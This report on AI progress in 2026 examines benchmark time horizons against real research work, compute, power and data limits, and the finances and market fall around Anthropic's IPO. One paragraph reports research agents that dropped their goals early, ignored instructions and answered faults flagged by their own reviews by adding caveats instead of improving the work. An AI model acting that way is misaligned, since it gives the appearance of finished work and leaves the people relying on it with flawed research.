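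A 46% success rate saves researchers less than 46% of their time, because somebody has to find out which attempts succeeded. If a person would take three hours over a task and has to do it again whenever the agent fails, that success rate saves 83 minutes on average, before any checking. A test that runs in seconds leaves nearly all of that saving. If checking takes an hour, only 23 minutes are left, and if it takes an hour and a half, delegating takes longer than doing the task oneself. TechRadar reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. When work is easy to check, developers can train models on it more easily and users can trust the results sooner.

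Counts of activity have the same problem. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, code shipped per active contributor at OpenAI is several times its pre-2025 level, and experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But OpenAI cautioned that more lines of code don't translate neatly into research progress.

### Is the gap one of level or of growth?

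In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses the companies' figures to argue that the well-known charts badly mislead people about both current AI ability and future growth. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and tool failures. Benchmarks imply task lengths of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his estimates.

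Naam is right that there is a large gap in level, but these ratios exaggerate it. His benchmark horizons are extrapolated from the ECI. The longest 80% horizon he shows from METR itself is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times his OpenAI figure. Models improved between then and October, so the true ratio is probably higher than 15, but a good part of the ratio of 33 depends on a rule of thumb that nobody has tested at horizons this long.

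Expertise probably explains more of the gap. METR timed people who were new to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates are presumably for its own researchers. If specialists are 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between 2-fold and 7-fold. A task that takes a newcomer nine hours can take a specialist one hour. An employer would be replacing the specialist, and so should plan with the shorter time instead of the benchmark figure.

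Naam's claim about growth is more important, because under exponential growth even a large gap closes quickly. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. A rough check is possible with the success rates for March and October. Taking the two bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric middle of each) and drawing METR's type of curve through them gives these horizons:

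| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, the length of real-work tasks that models can complete grew almost as fast as the length of benchmark tasks, which has doubled about every four months. METR's best estimate for benchmark tasks in February was 12 hours, 14 times the March figure for real work. The benchmark figure reported in the autumn, a working week, was 18 times the October figure for real work. The gap therefore widened slightly, but errors in these estimates could explain the change. At an 80% success rate, Naam's complaint holds, and progress on real work was very slow.

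The two results differ because the curve of success against task length became flatter. In March, an agent's odds of success halved when the task doubled in length, and by October they fell by only 37%. Agents gained most on the longest tasks, and a flat curve reaches 80% success only on very short tasks. One explanation is that some failures have little to do with length. If 15% of tasks are impossible because of unclear instructions or broken tools, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon may hardly move even as it gets much better at the tasks that are possible.

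The 80% estimates are also fragile, because they extend the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as any in the two bands. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only eight minutes. Naam had monthly figures, so his estimate has a firmer basis than a curve through two points. But four months is a short time to establish a growth rate, particularly when the mix of tasks may be changing.

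Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, which would take 20 months at the benchmark pace of one every four months, or about eight years at one every 19 months. People who want agents to make a first attempt at long jobs can reasonably plan on the faster rate, but people who want to stop checking the agents' work can't yet.

### Tasks that need judgement

OpenAI's researchers had already decided what they wanted done, but METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks in which much of the difficulty is deciding what is worth doing or what makes a good argument. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

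The second task shows how testers can measure judgement. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026) lists a set of rated conceptual arguments among its five test tasks. Once people have rated the arguments, a tester can compare a model's ratings with theirs. A developer could also train a model on such ratings, so more kinds of work may become checkable. But the model would be learning to agree with the raters, which helps only to the extent that they are right.

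Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR's own staff. Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, but they are some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning has not improved models' judgement.

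In July 2026, outside researchers Peter Kirgis and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they gave agents whole research projects. They asked the people who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave agents those questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or looked them up. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both outright.

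AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes what went wrong, based on over a hundred hours the team spent reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then quickly rejected them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own automated reviews identified many of the faults the experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the papers instead of doing better research. Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

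Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the work, and they may have favoured the approach they had spent months on. The logs are stronger evidence, because a reviewer's bias can't make an agent stop early or ignore its instructions. The logs also suggest that more time and money alone would not have helped, since the agents left so much of both unused. However, some of these failings look correctable through training, and the result was already five months old by December.

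### What to expect if the benchmark trend continues

The benchmark trend is good evidence that agents will complete longer tasks when somebody has specified the job and can easily check the result. Success rates on real work should also rise, but from a lower level. Between March and October, the odds of success at OpenAI rose 2.9-fold on two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the odds rise by the same factors over the next seven months, success rates in May 2027 will be 71% on the shorter tasks and 66% on the longer ones. If the rates are still near 50% by then on a similar mix of tasks, that would strongly support Naam's view.

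Reliability without supervision and good judgement each need separate evidence. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Progress on those tasks could still be fast. An OpenAI pretraining researcher claimed to still have a better sense than AI agents of which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this advantage would last.

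## Can computing power, electricity and data keep growing?

Developers improve their models by using more computing power and by finding methods that get more out of it. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer trains a model with five times as many operations as last year, and better methods make each operation as useful as three of last year's, its effective compute has grown 15-fold.

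If growth in physical compute then falls from 5x to 2x a year while methods keep improving at 3x, effective compute would grow 6x a year instead of 15x. After three years it would be 216 times its starting level instead of 3,375 times. Capabilities would slow much less, because they rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, and on a logarithmic scale 6x growth is two-thirds as fast as 15x. If the ECI follows that pattern, its rise would slow from 14 points a year to about nine. Models would still be improving faster than they did before reasoning training, but the forecast of fast progress would be wrong.

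### How fast compute is growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers use more chips at once, run them for longer and buy better ones. Evidence for the newest models is thin, though, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. Epoch AI's largest listed estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run of December 2026 would be ten times that size.

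The hardware for such a run exists. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia chip that dominated the market in 2023. Running all its chips for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, using 8-bit arithmetic, would give about 10²⁸ FLOP, twice what the trend implies. But Colossus 2 has several users, and nobody has announced a run that uses the whole site.

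The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Epoch AI expects no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several bigger sites should open and return growth to its trend. The largest of these, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

The total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Growth may have slowed further recently, but Epoch AI says the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

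The computing power used in training runs can grow faster than chip sales for a while if runs get longer or use a larger share of the world's chips, but neither trend can continue indefinitely. A developer that trains one model for more than a year ends up with a product built on old methods. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs accounted for about a third of all scaling since 2018, and suggests that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Removing that third, measured on a logarithmic scale, would reduce 5x growth to about 3x.

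### What analysts expected in 2024

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year, the rate it measured at the time. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That run would exceed GPT-4's by the same factor that GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. GPT-2, released in 2019, could barely write coherent paragraphs.

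The study estimated the largest training run each limit would allow by 2030. The last column below is a separate calculation that starts from Grok 4 and assumes growth of 5x a year.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | When 5x growth would cross this range |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 2027–2029 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2027–2030 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2028–2031 |
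| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2028–2033 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2030–2033 |

The ranges are wide, and the study's conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because it would still hold if growth slowed considerably. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 400 times the size of Grok 4's, but reaching that size by the end of 2030 requires growth of only 3x a year. At 5x a year, the largest run would reach 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by then, which exceeds the study's estimate of what the power supply could support.

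Epoch's later report, *AI in 2030*, again argued that exponential growth will probably continue to 2030. It listed shortages of chips or energy, a change in investors' mood, and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory, and factories need specialised equipment to package them together. The 2024 study predicted that memory and packaging would limit production more than the processors would. It calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5x to 3x a year, it will pass 100 million during 2027, so supply is growing well ahead of the pace such a run would require.

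Buyers still can't get all the AI chips and memory they want. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 while customers asked for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. In *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, Alderson notes that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expects shortages to worsen through 2027 and ease in 2028 as new factories open. This is one commentator's forecast, and AI chips use a different type of memory from the one he priced. But manufacturers have been converting production lines for ordinary memory to make more of the type AI chips use, so high prices for one suggest that both types are in short supply.

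A less obvious limit is the share of the world's supply that the leading developers already use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about 4x a year and the world's about 3x. If the two companies start with 20% and both grow at OpenAI's rate, while the world's total keeps growing at 3x, they will have 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. If the world's total grows at only 2.5x, as chip sales now do, they will reach 80% in about three years. After that they can gain little more share, so their growth has to slow towards that of the total.

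For the leaders' computing power to keep growing 4x a year from then on, the world's spending on chips would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year, because a dollar buys only 49% more performance each year. It is unclear whether investors would pay for that. The leaders are probably still gaining share for now. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Those figures may overstate the growth in computing power, since the price of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026. American export controls limit Chinese developers more tightly.

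### Electricity and the grid

The 2024 study projected that power would be the first constraint on larger training runs. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require 5,000 times as much computation, but the study assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic would double that gain, and runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

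Later estimates are similar or higher. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch projection that the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. For comparison, OpenAI's data centres had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and today's largest single sites are approaching 1 gigawatt.

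The study estimated that by 2030, building and running power stations for a training cluster would cost about 40% as much as its chips. A company already buying the chips could probably afford that. Delays are harder to avoid. In 2024, connecting a new power plant to the grid in the United States took about five years on average, a new transmission line typically took ten years, and a transformer could take two years to arrive.

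Yet developers now build gigawatt data centres in about two years. Some avoid part of the wait by generating electricity on site or building beside an existing power station, and the study found that gas and solar plants could be built in under two years. Long construction times also make near-term growth unusually easy to foresee. Epoch tracks planned sites through permits, company statements and satellite images. It found no sign that, before 2028, growth of the largest sites will stay below trend for long, and it found that faster growth is unlikely. If power does limit growth, it will more likely do so towards 2030, when a single training run would need several gigawatts and few places could supply them.

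### Training data

If model size and training text grow together, as Hoffmann's team advised, 100 times the compute requires 10 times the text. The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch estimated that the indexed web had around 500 trillion, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. Training on all of it would mean about 30 times as much data and 30 times as many parameters, which would take about 900 times the compute. If compute grows 4x a year, developers would run out of text in about 2029.

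Developers can stretch the supply of training data by adding images and video, which might roughly triple it. They can also use computing power to produce more text, by having a model generate many answers and keeping only the ones that pass a check. Epoch estimated that generating a whole dataset this way would about double the cost of training. As a precedent, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much computing power to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program, as to train the network itself. But training too heavily on a model's own output can degrade the next model, and nobody had yet shown the method working for pretraining at frontier scale.

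Developers could keep generating data for programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but models' abilities in law, management or history would depend more on what people had already written. Benchmarks might show hardly any slowdown, because they tend to test tasks with answers that are easy to check.

### Delays within very large runs

During training, each update to the model must wait for the previous one to finish. More chips can process a larger batch of text between updates, but past a certain size, larger batches teach the model little more. The time between updates therefore limits how much training fits into a year, however many chips a developer owns.

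Spreading a training run across the country would add a tolerable delay. If an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre connected data centres across the United States, signals would take at least 0.11 seconds to travel for each update, and about 240 million updates would fit into 300 days. At 60 million tokens per update, the run could process nearly a thousand times as many tokens as the largest dataset known in 2024 contained. Delays between chips in the same cluster set a tighter limit, because data passes through a model's layers in sequence and chips have to exchange results at each layer. Epoch estimated that these delays would cap runs at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, so they should limit growth only after the other constraints do, probably after 2030.

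### Were the recent gains a one-off?

Progress could also slow while chips and power are still plentiful, if the most efficient ways to use them run out. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues that this is happening with reinforcement learning (RL). He starts with a chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on an American school mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times as much computing power per question raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The chart's line for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so Ord infers that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much computing power. A later chart, for OpenAI's o3, fits this pattern fairly well.

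The poor returns from reinforcement learning hardly mattered while it was a tiny part of the training budget. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by roughly a million, which is impossible for the foreseeable future. The remaining option is to let models work longer on each question, which developers pay for every time somebody uses the model.

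The prediction described earlier, that growth in METR's time horizons will slow, rests on the same reasoning, but models would keep the gains they had already made. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, instead of every seven months, they would end up about ten times longer than they otherwise would have been, and that lead would remain even if growth then returned to its old rate.

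Fast progress through November 2026 is consistent with Ord's forecast. In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he expected only a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027, because developers could still increase reinforcement learning tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. His account also predicts the faster trend among reasoning models for as long as reinforcement learning is cheap to expand.

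Epoch replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreeing that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come with longer reasoning. But it doubted that the cost would last, because the price of a given level of capability falls roughly 5x to 10x a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold. Epoch also doubted the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of its chart and there were few points from which to estimate a slope. In another study, an improved training method more than doubled the slope, though at a much smaller scale.

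The second objection is stronger. Ord's rule comes from one company's early models, before developers had much reason to economise on reinforcement learning. The first objection concerns a slightly different question, since cheap access to last year's capability doesn't by itself make the best models more capable. But it does free computing power that a developer can use to run models for longer. According to Epoch, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about three years if use stayed constant.

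Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10x a year, far faster than capacity, though it calls these figures highly uncertain. If that continues, developers will have to choose between serving more customers, letting models work longer for each one, and training the next model.

### How fast are methods improving?

Estimates of how quickly algorithmic efficiency is improving differ widely. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024, using models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year. Epoch's later estimate from the ECI is about sixfold a year. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

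The threefold estimate and Scher's measure different things. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, so it misses reinforcement learning and other later training. Scher looked for the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute and tracked how that minimum fell over time, which measures how little compute followers need to catch up.

Developers can catch up with a leader using less compute by training on its model's answers. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later a rival matches it with 2 × 10²⁴, a 50-fold reduction. If the rival trained on the leader's answers, it also relied on the leader's compute, which the calculation leaves out. So the leader couldn't necessarily use 10²⁶ FLOP now to build a model that would have needed 50 times as much a year ago. Small models trained on a larger model's answers also tend to do better on benchmarks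 than in other work, which exaggerates the saving. The high figures are therefore a better guide to how quickly a capability spreads, and the lower ones to how quickly the best models improve.

The choice changes the effect of a compute slowdown less than one might expect. The table shows the effect if growth in physical compute falls from 5x to 2x a year, methods keep improving at the rate shown, and the ECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute.

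| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute growth before | Effective compute growth after | ECI points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 6x | 9.3 |
| 6x | 30x | 12x | 10.2 |
| 16x | 80x | 32x | 11.1 |
| 60x | 300x | 120x | 11.8 |

Progress falls below 14 points a year in every row. It may fall further, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. Epoch AI has estimated that experiments use about a third of AI's electricity, roughly as much as training does. To keep up 14 points a year, yearly efficiency gains would have to be 2.5 times as large: 7.5x instead of 3x, or 15x instead of 6x. Researchers would have to achieve this while their computing power grew more slowly, unless AI models did much more of the work.

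## Can investors and customers keep paying?

Most of the money for chips and power stations comes from a few large technology companies, which use some of the computing power themselves and rent the rest to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Customers pay developers far more than they did a year ago, but spending has risen so fast that even very profitable companies now need outside money.

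### What the technology companies are spending

Capital spending is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and equipment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. That was 84% more than a year earlier, which implies about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025. It was also 84% of what they spent in the whole of 2024. Their plans for 2026 grew during the year:

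| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. But the table leaves out Oracle, Elon Musk's SpaceX, and the specialist cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius. Those four add about $240 billion, according to figures in *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), though Oracle's share covers a financial year that ends in May 2027.

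Amazon has said it will spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026. Bank of America estimates that the big cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion that year and run about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Together, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle already spend more on property and equipment than their operations generate in cash. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) calculates from their filings that the gap was $31.8 billion in their latest quarter. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

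### What developers earn and owe

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. American rules require such a document to include audited full-year accounts, but part-year figures can usually be unaudited. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Its 2025 figures became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

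| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $5.2 billion | $25.1 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $1.3 billion | $104.0 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $60.4 billion | Press reports |

Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of how its business is doing. Some investors hold notes that they can convert into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to this and similar changes. In the nine months that the loss covers, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they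 used.

The operating result is a better guide. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It had bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

OpenAI's revenue for 2026 is much less certain. Reuters sources cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) said that OpenAI told investors in October it was earning at a rate of $50 billion a year and expected that rate to reach $70 billion by the end of December. OpenAI declined to comment. On 4 December, The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* cited a Wall Street Journal report that the rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20%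 below target.

RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026) reports that the Journal's sources largely blame the shortfall on the weak reception of GPT-6.2. But that model was not yet out when Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October, so its reception can't explain all of it.

Developers have also promised to buy computing power for years ahead. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Some of the contracts have conditions, so Anthropic could end up paying less, but much of the total is firm. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal figures that include $252 billion Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity.

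Anthropic can easily pay the first year's bill. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing. Paying for later years will depend on revenue growth. The commitments to 2030 average $105 billion a year. Computing costs were 57% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and at that share Anthropic would need revenue of about $185 billion a year to meet the commitments. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

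Anthropic's revenue will reach $185 billion in about a year and a half if it grows 20% a quarter, less than half the latest rate. If it grows 5% a quarter, it won't reach that level until 2031, after those payments are due.

### How much revenue would cover the spending?

A rough calculation shows how much customers would have to pay to support the whole build-out. If the four largest companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and the hardware lasts five years, they need to recover $146 billion a year. Suppose the gross margin is 50%, meaning here that half of customers' payments remain after running costs such as electricity and staff, before any charge for the hardware. Customers would then have to pay twice the amount to be recovered, or $292 billion a year for five years.

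Anthropic and OpenAI together earn at a rate of about $118 billion a year, or 40% of that. They are not the only customers, so growth in cloud revenue is a useful second comparison. Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure took in about $39 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which is $157 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic and OpenAI are large cloud customers, so the two figures overlap and can't be added together. Neither figure includes what Google and Meta gain from using AI in their own products.

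Revenue is therefore well short of the requirement, though much of the equipment has only just begun to earn anything. The requirement itself changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Gross margin | Hardware lasts 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $973 billion | $584 billion | $417 billion |
| 50% | $487 billion | $292 billion | $209 billion |
| 70% | $348 billion | $209 billion | $149 billion |

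Halving either the margin or the lifetime doubles the revenue required. The margin matters more in practice because it is harder to estimate. Anthropic spent 47% of its revenue on costs other than computing in the first nine months of 2026, which left 53% for computing. That 53% also has to cover electricity and the cloud companies' profits, so 50% for hardware alone is a high estimate. A price war would lower the margin further, and OpenAI has already cut prices on its cheaper models. The rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 suggests that older chips were still earning well, and buildings and power equipment last much longer than any chip.

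The example understates the revenue needed in two other ways. It assumes investors only get their money back. If they also want 10% a year, the annual revenue required rises from $292 billion to about $385 billion. It also covers only one year of spending. Each additional year at the same level adds another $292 billion, so by the fifth year customers would have to pay $1.46 trillion annually. The companies can start with less revenue than that, but it has to grow several-fold before the hardware wears out.

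### Is it a bubble?

People who call the spending a bubble often point to circular financing. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid anything. Such ties are common. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it.

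The accounts suggest that circular money matters less for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic's customers paid it $33.2 billion in nine months, well above its $18.8 billion computing bill. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 covered only 38% of its costs, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. Circularity also distorts the suppliers' results. Amazon's cloud business has a $578 billion backlog of orders, and Anthropic has committed to spend $110 billion with Amazon. If the backlog includes that contract, nearly a fifth of it depends on Anthropic.

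Debt makes a revenue shortfall more dangerous, because companies must repay lenders even if customers don't turn up. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. These companies have large profits to draw on, but their smaller partners often don't. Arab48's *أنثروبيك" تسجل إيرادات بنحو 17 مليار دولار وخسائر تتجاوز 23 مليارًا* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns about such partners in its prospectus. Some suppliers rely on outside finance to buy chips and build sites, and if that finance becomes unavailable or more expensive, Anthropic could get its computing power late, at a higher price, or not at all.

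Customers have been slow to profit from AI. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and many expected to wait years for a payoff. Yet 73% planned to raise their AI budgets over the next year, and none planned a cut. Those plans are good news for developers in 2027, but the survey took place before the market fell, and executives could still lose patience.

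The best reply to these concerns is that customers keep spending more, probably because they find the products useful. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and the number spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year.

Some of this demand may be less durable, because rivals buy access to Claude to train their own models on its answers, a practice Anthropic is trying to stop. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the company has not said how much revenue these purchases bring in.

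Demand for AI is real and large, but the spending plans depend on it continuing to grow very fast. The evidence supports that worry, which is narrower than the claim that AI is a bubble. OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn shows that a leading developer can stop growing within a quarter. If its customers went to Anthropic or Google, that is bad for OpenAI and its lenders but not for the industry. Fourth-quarter results should show whether they did.

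### The market fall of November 2026

Share prices began to fall before November. The Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, peaked in early October. At the end of that month, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft together lost $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting their results. Alphabet accounted for most of the loss.

The sharpest drop came on 5 November, after the Democrats made large gains in the American midterm elections. The broader Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, Nvidia 9% and the chipmaker AMD 17%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Investors feared restrictions on data centres. Business Today's *Wall Street bleeds* reports that the incoming governor of Texas had pledged to halt data-centre approvals until the state passed new protections, and that Texas has 27% of the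 country's planned capacity.

Inflation of 3.8% and the prospect of higher interest rates then added to the pressure. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq-100 was about 20% below its peak at its low in late November. The index fell another 2.6% on 4 December, after the news of OpenAI's missed target and while Nvidia was dealing with a scandal over its security practices. Oracle lost 9.4% because of its dependence on OpenAI. An economist quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data* thought the bubble was deflating rather than bursting. The fall is poor evidence about whether AI spending will pay off, because politics, interest rates and Nvidia's troubles were all involved.

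Anthropic's listing on 19 November was a more direct test of investor demand. Two days earlier, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) had proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong enough that Anthropic sold 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and TSMC, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, so about a quarter of the money came from Anthropic's suppliers and partners.

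Still, prospective buyers had valued Anthropic at only $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after the fall of 5 November, down from as much as $2 trillion in early October. Some purchases also had little to do with the company's prospects. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an analytics firm that expected index funds to buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

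Press accounts of the fall mention no developer that cut its plans in response, though some may have. Microsoft had lowered its 2026 figure by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries by other companies. Meta raised the bottom of its range at the same time. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut within six months.

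### What a financing shock would do

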